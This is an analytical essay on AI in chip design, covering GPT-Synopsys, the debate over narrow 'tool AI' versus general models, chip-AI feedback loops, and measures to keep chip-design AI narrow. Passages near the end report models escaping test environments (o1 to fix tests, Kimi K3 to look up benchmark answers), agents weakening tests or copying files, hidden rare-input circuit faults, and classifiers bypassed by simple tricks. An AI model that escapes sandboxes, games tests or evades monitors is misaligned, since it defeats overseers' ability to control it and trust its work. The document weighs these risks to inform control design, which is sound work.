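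Siemens' EDA business grew by over 30% in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. The boom in AI chips probably explains much of that growth, but it would be unlikely if general models were already replacing EDA engines. In July, Siemens agreed to buy Precision Innovations, a company closely involved in developing OpenROAD.

### What is GPT-Synopsys?

GPT-Synopsys is a planned version of OpenAI's technology that specialises in operating Synopsys's tools. Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced it on 30 September, two days after Autopilot. Under their multi-year agreement, OpenAI licenses Synopsys's EDA tools to develop the model, and the companies sell it together and share the revenue.

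A general model can already run EDA tools through an agent, as OpenAI's did when it used Synopsys tools to check its rewrites of AMD's circuits. OpenAI and Synopsys want GPT-Synopsys to learn to use the tools during training. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* describes a model that runs the tools as an expert engineer would, interprets their output and keeps improving the design. An engineer could ask it to reduce a block's power or fix its timing, then review the result after the agent had verified it.

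The licence matters because a model can learn much more from running a tool than from reading its manual. The companies haven't described their training method in detail, but reinforcement learning would be an obvious choice. The model might change a circuit, run an equivalence checker and then measure the timing. It would receive no reward if the circuit's behaviour had changed, and otherwise a larger reward for a faster circuit. CodeV-R1 learned in a similar way from a simulator. With Synopsys's tools, a model could also learn about timing, power and layout, where public training data is scarce and a good answer is hard to recognise by reading it.

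Customers will use the model on OpenAI's servers and pay for computing, the model and tool licences as a bundle. Their own agents will be able to call it, and it will also work with Autopilot. The companies promise not to train on customers' data, but the designs still leave the customer's computers, so the promise addresses only part of the worry that led NVIDIA to build ChipNeMo.

Under the revenue-sharing deal, OpenAI gets a sales channel into chip companies and access to tools that would take it years to rebuild. Synopsys gets a share of what customers spend on the model, and agents that try hundreds of designs may also need more tool licences than human engineers do. Both companies therefore benefit if models use the tools more, and neither has an obvious reason to replace them soon.

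GPT-Synopsys is not finished. The September announcement says that early work with chip companies is under way, but gives no release date or test score. In December, Sanjay Bali of Synopsys still described the model in Design & Reuse's *Making AI Smarter at Engineering* as "being developed". OpenAI's results with AMD and Jalapeño came from its other models. They show what GPT-Synopsys might build on, but not how much the extra training helps.

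### Is specialisation coming back?

The announcement could be read as a return to specialised models, because OpenAI would have little reason to license expensive tools and train a separate version if general models were already good enough at chip design. That reading also fits the evidence from ChipNeMo, which had its greatest advantage where the general model lacked private information. The detailed behaviour of a commercial timing tool is also private information, and a model may not be able to learn it from a manual alone.

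Synopsys has a more direct result in favour of specialisation. It worked with NVIDIA and the AI company Prime Intellect to train a Nemotron model further for one verification task. According to Design & Reuse, the trained model, working with Synopsys's verification agent, needed about one-eleventh as many tokens as a leading general model and had an 11% better pass rate on test coverage.

For a company that runs agents all day, that saving could matter more than the small gain in coverage. An open model can also run on a customer's own computers, even ones with no internet connection. But Synopsys tested its own product on a single task and didn't name the general model. Part of the advantage may have come from the agent software, which would help a general model too.

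The other interpretation is that general models are taking over the role of specialist models. GPT-Synopsys will start from an OpenAI frontier model, which supplies the reasoning, the programming skill and probably most of the knowledge of Verilog. The chip training adds skill with one vendor's tools. If the agreement allows it, OpenAI could later include some of that training in its ordinary models, and the separate version might then have little to offer. General models seem to have caught up at writing RTL partly through similar training.

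The second reading fits GPT-Synopsys better. In 2023, a chip company built its own specialist model from a general model that anyone could download. In this deal, the leading EDA vendor relies on a general AI company for the model and contributes the tools and expertise. Specialised training still seems worthwhile, but the specialist model is becoming a version of the general model instead of an alternative to it. Cost and privacy can still favour a smaller model for a job that a company repeats thousands of times, as the Nemotron result illustrates.

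OpenAI could help settle the question by giving GPT-Synopsys and its best ordinary model the same tools, documents and budget, and publishing the results on new designs. If GPT-Synopsys did much better, that would show that training on the tools teaches something that instructions and feedback can't easily replace. If its lead shrank with each new general model, the case for absorption would be stronger.

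Cognichip, a start-up founded in 2024, is betting that chip design will still need a specialist model. It is training its own, called Artificial Chip Intelligence, which is meant to handle the physics of circuits as well as their code. Chip companies guard their designs, so Cognichip has had to create artificial training data and license real data from partners. It says its technology could cut development costs by 75% and halve development time. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that Cognichip had raised another $60 million but could not yet point to a chip designed with its system. So far, there is much better public evidence for general models.

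### Which software leads at each step?

The table combines these results with those on writing and checking circuits. "Leads" means the software has the best public results or is the one chip companies rely on.

| Design step | What leads | What general models do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing RTL | General models | Write and correct small circuits well, but struggle with large designs |
| Answering questions about private designs | Unsettled | Do well when a search finds the right document |
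| Building testbenches | General models | Catch most bugs but often miss coverage targets |
| Writing single assertions | Roughly tied with small specialist models | Translate stated properties well, but choose weak ones |
| Simulation, proof and equivalence checking | EDA engines | Run the tools and act on their reports |
| Logic synthesis | EDA engines | Rewrite the RTL beforehand and write the scripts |
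| Designing arithmetic circuits | Unsettled between learned optimisers and general models | Improve circuits that people had already optimised |
| Laying out logic cells | Learned optimisers | Little public evidence |
| Arranging large blocks | Disputed between learned optimisers and conventional placers | Suggest regions for a placer to use |
| Placing and routing gates | EDA engines | Choose settings and improve parts of the placement code |
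| Choosing tool settings | Learned optimisers in commercial tools | Beat a standard optimiser on open-source tools |
| Repairing timing | EDA engines, run by engineers or agents | Propose changes and run the tools again |
| Signoff | EDA engines certified by the foundry | Explain violations and suggest fixes |

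## Does the shift undercut the case for keeping chip-design AI narrow?

The shift partly undercuts the case. General models now do much of the work that starts from written language, so a company that wants the best AI help with a whole chip will probably use a system that can do far more than design chips. But learned optimisers such as NVCell are still narrow and useful, and nobody has made a serious public attempt to build a strong narrow system for the rest of the job. The evidence therefore counts against expecting chip-design AI to stay narrow by default, but much less against the idea that it could be narrow.

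The shift also leaves intact much of the best-known writing in favour of limited AI, because the three main proposals don't require every system to be narrow.

### What the advocates of limited AI propose

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI", according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to the user. The equivalent in chip design is a program that proposes a layout and lets the engineer decide whether to use it.

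*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services with limited tasks rather than one agent with its own goals. Engineering design is one of its main examples. One component communicates with the customer, another turns the request into a formal specification, and the core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Drexler expects these components to be specialised, and he names integrated-circuit design as a field with its own methods.

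Drexler wants to limit a system's task rather than its knowledge. A translation system may need to know some chemistry and history, but all it does is turn one text into another. He also wants design systems to offer people several options, with honest estimates of the benefits and drawbacks of each. For a chip, one layout might use less power and another less area. A system rewarded whenever the engineer accepts its proposal could gain by understating the power, while one rewarded for predicting accurately how each layout would perform has no such incentive.

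The physicist Anthony Aguirre judges AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that society should not build systems that are very strong in all three. He considers systems with only one of these features the least problematic, such as Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which he describes as "capable but narrow and very controllable". He considers systems with two more useful but says they need careful management.

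Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, counts any AI as a tool if people can control it and it helps them reach particular goals. The definition doesn't mention narrowness. He wants national safety standards that are stricter for more dangerous systems, just as governments regulate fentanyl more than hammers. A general model could qualify if its developer showed that people could control it.

None of the three discusses the chip-design systems below, so the table applies their general rules.

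| System | Drexler | Aguirre | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell, which lays out logic cells | Acceptable, as a service with a limited task | Among the least problematic | Acceptable, probably with little regulation |
| A general model that suggests Verilog to an engineer | Acceptable if its task is limited | Acceptable with careful management | Acceptable if it meets safety standards |
| A general agent that designs a processor unattended | Better divided into separate tasks, with people choosing the design | Needs great care, and is unacceptable if it is close to superhuman general AI | Acceptable only if its developer can show control |

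### The argument and its gaps

The simplest case for narrow chip-design AI, which is stricter than any of these proposals, goes like this:

1. Systems that can only design chips can do it very well.
2. Such systems lack the breadth that makes general AI dangerous.
3. So society can have the benefits of AI chip design without the dangers of general AI.

The evidence bears most directly on the first claim, which is true of some design steps and unproven for others. PrefixRL designs excellent adders and can't do anything else. But no system confined to chip design has matched the best general models at writing RTL from a description, and Verkor's agent for designing processors ran on general models.

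Much of the difference comes from the form of the input. Narrow optimisers do well when a task starts with something formal, such as a netlist or a working adder, while general models lead when it starts with prose. To design the temperature alarm from the earlier example, a system has to interpret the word "exceeds" correctly, and it may need to understand what the alarm is for. Aguirre notes a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, which need a lot of knowledge about the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving sounds like a narrow task.

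The second claim is close to true by definition. The evidence about chip design doesn't weaken it, but it does show that many products sold for chip design aren't narrow in this sense.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. One is that companies would use narrow systems even when general ones were better or more convenient. The other is that better chips are harmless, which is doubtful because many of them run general AI. AlphaChip is narrow, yet Google has used it to help design several generations of its AI processors. Other systems and people can misuse the computing power that a narrow design tool helps create, even if the tool itself can't.

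### Does competition favour general models?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only inform people will lose out to systems that act. He expects agents to be more intelligent, more efficient and more valuable because they can learn from the results of their own actions.

Chip design supports him on this point, since models solve far more problems when they can run tests and revise their work. Asking a person to approve every step would remove much of the benefit. If an engineer took five minutes to approve each of 200 simulator runs, the approvals alone would take almost 17 hours.

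However, Gwern's argument is about autonomy, not breadth. PrefixRL is extremely narrow, but it acts and learns in the way he describes, by trying changes to an adder and learning from the rewards. A general model that only answers questions isn't an agent. His argument explains why chip companies want agents, but not why those agents should also know about law or medicine.

The commercial case for breadth is mostly about shared costs. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of training over customers in every industry, while the developer of a chip-only model has to recover it from chip companies. A chip company that rents a general model also benefits when the developer improves it for other customers. Customer demand also pushes developers towards autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI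 companies build agents because their users want them.

Drexler expected efficiency to favour narrow systems. A developer who optimises a system for one task should remove whatever that task doesn't need, because "off-task activities will incur efficiency costs". There is some evidence for this in the Nemotron model that Synopsys and its partners trained for one verification task, which needed far fewer tokens than a leading general model. Aguirre adds that high running costs already encourage companies to distil large models by training smaller, more specialised ones to imitate them.

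Abilities that chip design doesn't need are cheap to keep. Gemini 3 Flash already writes small circuits for a fraction of a cent each, so a chip company would save very little by paying someone to remove the model's knowledge of history.

Advocates of narrow AI can fairly reply that companies' current preference for general models reflects convenience and doesn't prove that narrow tools couldn't match them. No company is known to have spent as much on a chip-only system as the leading labs spend on general models, and NVIDIA tried to preserve general abilities even in ChipNeMo. Regulation can also change which products succeed. Tegmark compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until they meet safety standards, regardless of demand.

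This reply shows that a strong narrow system might be possible, but such a system could still be worse than a general one. K2-Think, a general reasoning model, reportedly had no RTL in its training but matched an early version of the specialist CodeV-R1 on VerilogEval. If general reasoning helps this much with circuits, a narrow system would have to learn the same reasoning from chip data alone or be worse at chip design. Nobody has tested how large that disadvantage would be.

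### Does specialist training make a model narrow?

The shift usually doesn't undercut the case for narrow chip-design AI, because most chip-design language models start out as general ones. ChipNeMo kept nearly all of its base model's general abilities, and GPT-Synopsys will start from one of OpenAI's most capable models. The label "chip-design model" refers to the extra training and the intended customers, and doesn't mean the model can only do chip design.

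This mattered less when the base models were weak. Aguirre counts small language models among the least problematic systems because they are general but not very capable. CodeV-R1, with 7 billion parameters, fits that description. A specialist version of a leading model could be much more capable outside chip design, even with the same chip training. As developers move to stronger base models, the specialist label becomes a worse guide to safety.

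Aguirre himself suggests a compromise. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power could use half for general training and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. He expects the result to be superhuman at those tasks, with near-human general intelligence to support it. This could be safer than using all the computing power for general training, but the model still wouldn't be narrow. It would also be very different from ChipNeMo, whose chip training was tiny compared with its general training.

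Drexler would answer that broad knowledge is fine if the task is limited. That is true of a translation system that always returns a translation. But an adapted language model normally answers whatever question it receives, so its training alone doesn't limit its task in the way he means. The developer would also have to restrict what people can ask it to do and which tools it can use.

Learned optimisers such as NVCell and PrefixRL avoid this problem because they didn't start as language models, so they have no leftover general abilities to remove. Narrow systems can also be powerful without enormous amounts of training computation. Aguirre gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. But each optimiser covers only a small part of chip design, and none of them can read a specification.

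### What if a general agent runs the narrow tools?

Suppose a company uses only narrow optimisers and conventional engines for the technical work, but a general agent decides when to run them. The complete system is still at least as broad as the agent, which can search the company's files, write emails or create software unrelated to the chip.

Advocates of limited AI have anticipated combinations of this kind. Drexler writes that a broad, well-integrated set of AI services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He thinks such a set would be easier to control than a single all-purpose agent, because people could inspect and restrict the separate parts. Tegmark, who is more worried, predicts that the first AI to match people at essentially all mental work will be a language model combined with memory, databases, code compilers and other tools. He says research on controlling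 such combinations is still primitive. A chip-design agent with a simulator and a synthesis tool has the same basic structure.

Aguirre accepts combined systems if people can follow how the parts work together and no single part is close to superhuman general AI. In his version, the parts are limited and only the combination is both highly general and highly capable. Current chip-design agents differ because the language model is already general before anyone connects it to a tool. Removing its tools would make it worse at designing chips but not make it narrow.

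A company could get closer to Aguirre's version by giving ordinary software more control. In ChipArc, a fixed program already decides which of the model's edits to keep. A stricter system might use a general model only to turn the engineer's request into a formal specification, and leave the rest to narrow tools. But it would lose the model's ability to read an unexpected error and change the plan, which is a large part of why agents do so well.

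The best argument for using a general model anyway is that exact checks can limit the harm from a bad circuit. Suppose a model rewrites an adder so that it gives a wrong answer only when one of its 64-bit inputs has a particular value. A computer testing a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. An equivalence checker that finishes comparing the new adder with the original would find the fault, whether the model introduced it by mistake or deliberately. Few other fields can check an AI system's work this thoroughly.

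This protection has limits. A new design has no trusted original to compare it with, and a proof that the circuit is correct doesn't cover the agent's other actions. The agent could copy a confidential file while producing a correct adder. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Checking the finished work might not have revealed the escape.

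Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe the number. Tegmark also wants quantitative guarantees for general AI, and points out that jet engines must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. Engineers can come close to this standard for the logic of a circuit that has passed an equivalence check, but not yet for the general agent that wrote it.

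### When AI designs the chips that run AI

Better chips make it cheaper to train and run AI, and better AI may then help design the next chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call this the chip technology feedback loop. They compare it with two other feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI software and one in which AI and robots build more chip factories.

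The table gives their rough estimates. A loop accelerates if each improvement of a given size comes sooner than the last.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt new technology and make enough chips | 65% | About a million times |
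| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

For a loop to accelerate, doubling the research effort has to more than double the result. Historically, doubling everything that goes into hardware research has given about five doublings of computing power per dollar, or 32 times as much. Davidson and colleagues expect less from AI that doubles only the thinking, since researchers also need equipment and experiments. They also expect progress to get harder as chips approach physical limits, but still think computing power per dollar would probably more than double.

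These estimates assume that AI has taken over all the research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, the foundry TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. They also leave out regulation and conflict. The gains from general models so far are tiny in comparison. OpenAI's models cut the logic area of Jalapeño's matrix unit by about 10%. If OpenAI could fill all the freed space with more of the same circuits, the unit would do about 11% more work, while the table allows for a million-fold gain.

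Circuit design may be one of the easier parts of the loop to automate. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because hardware researchers learn specialised skills from one another and need physical experiments. But a circuit designer can get results from a simulator without waiting for a factory, much as a programmer can run a program. Simulators also make it easy for agents to practise on circuits.

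The feedback loop between chips and AI becomes tighter when the chip's designer is a general model like those that run on it. Better chips could help NVIDIA train PrefixRL faster, but PrefixRL doesn't improve when someone releases a better chatbot, and people have to build the next optimiser. With a general model, better reasoning or programming can also improve chip design without a separate project. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, presents this as company strategy in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describing chips, models and products as one system "with each layer strengthening the next".

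OpenAI says that earlier models helped design Jalapeño and that its latest ones are helping to optimise and program it, so the chip isn't quite a case of a model designing its own hardware. It also isn't only for OpenAI's models. SemiAnalysis calls it a general inference chip, and OpenAI showed the analysts the video game *Doom* running on it. Since Jalapeño runs models but doesn't train them, it would strengthen the loop mainly by letting OpenAI run more AI researchers at the same cost.

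Using a general model to design chips also creates a problem of trust. Aguirre wants the US government to develop security mechanisms inside AI chips, which could help it control the use of very powerful AI. If a general model designed those mechanisms, it would help build the controls on systems like itself. Narrow tools and independent proofs would be worth requiring for those circuits, even if a general model designed the rest of the chip.

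Manufacturing limits how fast the loop can run. Schwiger (2026), in *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, says that an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to develop, but Jalapeño took nine. Jalapeño still had to be fabricated and tested after tape-out. OpenAI's schedule has about 22 months between the first RTL and the first real use, and design took only nine of them. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, the other 13 months would have remained, so this cycle could have been at most 1.7 times as fast. In 22 months, a lab could complete seven three-month training runs in a row.

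Davidson and colleagues say that factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Companies can work on several generations at once, so new chips could arrive more often than every 22 months. Each chip would still reflect what AI could do when engineers finished the design, perhaps a year or more before the chip arrived.

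These delays also affect who benefits. Rapid progress in software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Davidson and colleagues expect power to spread more widely when progress depends on chips, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. An AI company that designs its own chips depends less on NVIDIA, but it still needs a foundry to make them.

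AI might eventually shorten the manufacturing delays too. For now, the quickest way for a general model to get more out of hardware is to write better programs for chips that are already installed, because that doesn't require a factory. OpenAI's models are doing this for Jalapeño.

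## Could chip-design AI still be kept narrow by choice?

Chip-design AI could partly be kept narrow by choice. Companies could use small models on their own machines, AI labs could remove circuit code from general models, and governments could restrict access to design tools or models. None of these measures has yet produced a system that designs chips well and can do little else. The most practical measure is to limit what a general agent may do, but the underlying model stays as broad as before.

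### Small models on a company's own machines

A company can download a small open model, train it on its own files and run it on its own computers. The main attraction is that unreleased designs never reach another company's servers. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters for this purpose. One set-up used Intel's TDX, which shields a program's memory from other software on the same machine. Models of this size need little memory, so they can run on modest local hardware.

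Price and speed matter mostly for jobs that a company repeats all day, like the verification task that Synopsys helped train a Nemotron model to do. For occasional use, general models are so cheap that a company would save very little by using a narrow one.

A small model is also less dangerous than a leading one, but only because it is weaker at almost everything. That protection will shrink as small models improve. Running a model locally also reduces safety, because a lab can watch for misuse on its own servers but not on a customer's.

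As with ChipNeMo, specialist training doesn't make these models narrow. The review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) lists more than 20 Verilog models that developers built on general or coding models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that also kept most of its general abilities after it was trained to write FORM, a specialist language for long algebraic calculations in physics. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, and its Python score fell by only 0.6 points. The training changed just 0.5% of the model's parameters, so heavier training might have erased more of those abilities.

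Some models specialised for Verilog do lose flexibility. *VeriInteresting* (2026) reports that some highly specialised models handled structured prompts badly, probably because their training examples all had the same rigid format. The paper treats this as a fault and recommends mixing general instructions back into the training. Developers want a model that understands its users, so they have a reason to undo accidental narrowing.

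### Could distillation leave only the chip-design skill?

In principle, a developer could distil a narrow model by training a small model from scratch only on a general model's answers about circuits. CodeV-R1 learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers about circuits, but it started as Qwen2.5-Coder, which could already write ordinary software.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI*, though not with chips. They first tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data alone. They trained networks on strings of 64 bits to classify whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each of four easy tasks used a different set of 4 bits, and a hard task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. Of 40 trained only on the hard task, none learned it, even after two billion examples.

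The easy tasks probably gave the networks partial results that they could combine. Chip design may work similarly, with reading, arithmetic and ordinary programming as the easier skills. If so, a model trained only on circuits would have trouble learning to design them from a written specification. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train good narrow models in many fields.

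They also tried to make a small language model for Python. Pruning a general model with 1 billion parameters, by cutting parts out and then retraining it briefly, worked better than distilling one from an 8-billion-parameter model. After retraining, it made almost no difference whether they had removed the parts that seemed least useful for Python or random parts. This suggests that the model has no separate "Python part" to keep, and it may have no separate "Verilog part" either.

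Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned language models could still do, so the experiment doesn't show that they were narrow. The best evidence that narrowing can work comes from their small bit-counting networks. After ordinary pruning, a little retraining could often bring back an unwanted skill. But when the team first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, the unwanted skill didn't return.

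Whether this would work for chip design depends on what makes large models good at it. If their ability consists of many separate skills, a developer should be able to copy only those that chip design needs. If it comes mostly from one general way of reasoning, a narrow copy will be either weak or not really narrow. K2-Think scored well on Verilog even though its training reportedly included no RTL, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

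### Removing chip design from general models

A lab could keep its general models out of chip design and leave the work to narrow tools. It would either filter circuit code out of the training data or try to remove what a model learned from that code after training.

The closest real case involves hacking. While preparing its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lab Moonshot found that the model was getting better at attacking software. According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the skill came from security material scattered through the general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could use recently disclosed flaws to write attacks that take control of real software, such as the Linux kernel.

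| Model | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with no obvious connection to security. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding the program, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill.

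Moonshot also started late. It built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the beginning can work much better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to know biology but not medicine, by hiding individual medical words and phrases from them. On medical text, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent on medical text to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

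Circuit code may be harder to separate than medicine. Verilog files are easy to find because they contain words such as `endmodule`, but the ideas in them also appear elsewhere. The Python expression `min(a + b, 255)` describes the saturating adder completely. A model that can interpret it needs only Verilog's syntax and width rules to write the circuit, and an agent could look those up in a manual. Filtering might do more damage to skills that are rarely learned from ordinary programs, such as tracking many signals that change at once, but nobody has published a test of this.

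A filter strict enough to remove everything related to circuits from the training data would also remove some textbooks on computer architecture and some code for controlling hardware, both of which help a model write fast ordinary software.

Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge after training, has so far been imprecise for Verilog. *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for making models based on LLaMA 3.1 8B forget particular designs, such as leaked test answers or private circuits, while still writing good Verilog. The harshest method trains a model to do worse on the unwanted designs. After three rounds, the overlap between the model's answers and those designs had fallen from 65.1% to under 2%, but its VerilogEval score had also fallen from 43% to 0. A gentler method left the score at 32% but reduced the overlap only to 60.3%.

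A lab that wanted a model with no chip-design skill would count a score of 0 as a success. But the team tested only Verilog, so the model may have lost its other abilities too. Researchers have little reason to find out, because they mostly want to keep the chip-design skill. For example, *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (2025) presents an unlearning method for hardware code that is meant to leave the model's coding ability intact.

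The skill is also easy to restore if the model is open. Rathi and Radford note that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of further training to restore the ability. Filtering was about ten times more resistant in their tests, but Verilog training can be cheap. CodeV-R1's training would have cost about $5,300 at $2 per processor-hour.

General models are the best available tools for writing RTL, and losing that help is the largest drawback of removing the skill from them. If every lab removed it, chip companies would have to do without until someone built a narrow replacement. If only one lab did, its customers could switch to another lab's model.

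### Controlling the design tools

A model that writes good RTL still needs EDA engines to turn it into an advanced chip, and three companies, Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence, sell most of them. The US government can restrict these sales quickly, as it did in May 2025, when the Commerce Department sent the three companies letters restricting sales to China. Cadence told investors that it now needed a licence to supply certain categories of EDA software and technology to organisations in China, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. The three companies hold more than 70% of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

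Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restrictions as a response to China's slow approval of rare-earth exports. They had nothing to do with keeping AI narrow. The US withdrew them on July 2, less than six weeks after the date of Siemens' letter, as part of a trade deal (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal*, 2025). Synopsys then began restoring its Chinese customers' access (Synopsys, 2025), and Siemens resumed sales and support, as its executive announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025).

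A government can cut off a whole country's access to chip-design tools within days, but it may also lift the restriction in exchange for something else. Using licences to keep AI narrow would require a different rule, based on who or what operates the tool. A vendor might allow engineers and learned optimisers to run its software but forbid general agents. That would be hard to enforce, because the tool runs a Tcl script the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

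Developers can use free tools instead of commercially licensed ones for much of the work before layout. Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Chinese research institutes, trained CodeV-R1 with the open-source programs Yosys and Icarus Verilog. Their automatic checker could test 15 circuits a second. It caught only 65% of the subtle errors that a language model had planted in clocked circuits, but it was good enough to train a strong small model.

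Free tools are weaker substitutes in the later stages of chip design. OpenROAD can produce a layout, but a company using an advanced manufacturing process needs signoff tools that the foundry trusts. Licence control could therefore make it hard for an unlicensed agent to finish an advanced chip, though it couldn't stop the agent from writing the RTL.

It also does little once an AI lab has a licence of its own. OpenAI will use Synopsys's tools to develop GPT-Synopsys. Synopsys could attach conditions to the licence, such as a ban on using the results to train OpenAI's ordinary models. If Synopsys later withdrew the licence, OpenAI would lose the tools, but the model would keep what it had learned from them.

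### Controlling access to the models

A lab that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. It could, for example, accept chip-design requests only from approved companies. Labs already use programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests, but Rathi and Radford say people can get past them with simple tricks. A user could also describe a circuit as a logic puzzle or ask for it in small pieces.

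Chip design is awkward to restrict in this way. Few people have a good reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, but almost everyone who asks for Verilog is a student, a hobbyist or an engineer, and a ban would mostly affect them. A lab could affect fewer of them by restricting only large designs, such as AI processors, but it would then have to recognise when a request for a single multiplier was part of such a design.

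A law or a lab's safety policy would also have to define the restricted ability. The 2025 export rules are a poor template because they covered EDA software and technology, which are products a vendor can list. A general model that writes Verilog and Tcl isn't obviously either of those, and a rule that counted it as EDA software would probably cover every strong coding model as well.

Open models are the biggest obstacle to keeping chip-design AI narrow by choice because, as Constantin notes, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Kimi K3, an open model, already solves most of CVDP's single-attempt design problems in ChipArc's loop, and companies could keep using it even if every closed lab refused chip-design work. Access rules could still matter for much better future models, but only if their developers don't release them openly.

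### Limiting what an agent may do

A chip company doesn't have to wait for a lab or a government to limit its agents. It can let a general model propose RTL and give control of the other steps to people or ordinary software. For example, it might divide the work like this:

| Action | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Edit the RTL of one block | The model |
| Run the simulator and equivalence checker | A fixed script, which sends the results to the model |
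| Change the tests or timing targets | An engineer |
| Start synthesis and layout | An engineer |
| Send files outside the company | An engineer |

The second row matters most for performance. Agents owe much of their success to test results, so a model that never saw any would be much less useful. A fixed script can supply the results without giving the model general control of the computer. The company would lose some flexibility, because the model couldn't try a new tool or write its own test when it got stuck. Engineers would also have to start the later steps, which would slow down work that an agent could do overnight.

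These limits restrict the harm an agent can do during the job. It can't weaken a test to make its circuit pass or email a design to someone. This arrangement is very close to Drexler's idea of limiting a system's task instead of its knowledge, and it works with any model, including a closed one.

The limits don't make the circuit itself safe. Wang, Shao and colleagues give the example of a model trained on sabotaged designs that writes a subtractor when asked for an adder. A simple test would catch that, but a fault that appears only after a rare input could get through, especially in a new design with no trusted original to compare it with. An engineer who approves the RTL would have to look for such faults as well as ordinary mistakes.

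The agent might also get past the limits. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company would need to cut the machine off from the internet, not just tell the model to stay within its permissions.

The model also remains just as general. The company's own staff could connect it to more tools in an afternoon, and another customer could be using the same model to write software or run a business. Permission limits therefore make one use of the model easier to control, but they can't reduce the number of highly capable general models, which is what advocates of narrow AI want most.

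Companies that sell chip-design AI are moving towards giving it broader permissions. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, reports that engineers will be able to give GPT-Synopsys a design goal and leave the work to its agents until there is a verified result to review. A customer could still choose to let the model write only RTL, but would give up most of what the product is for.
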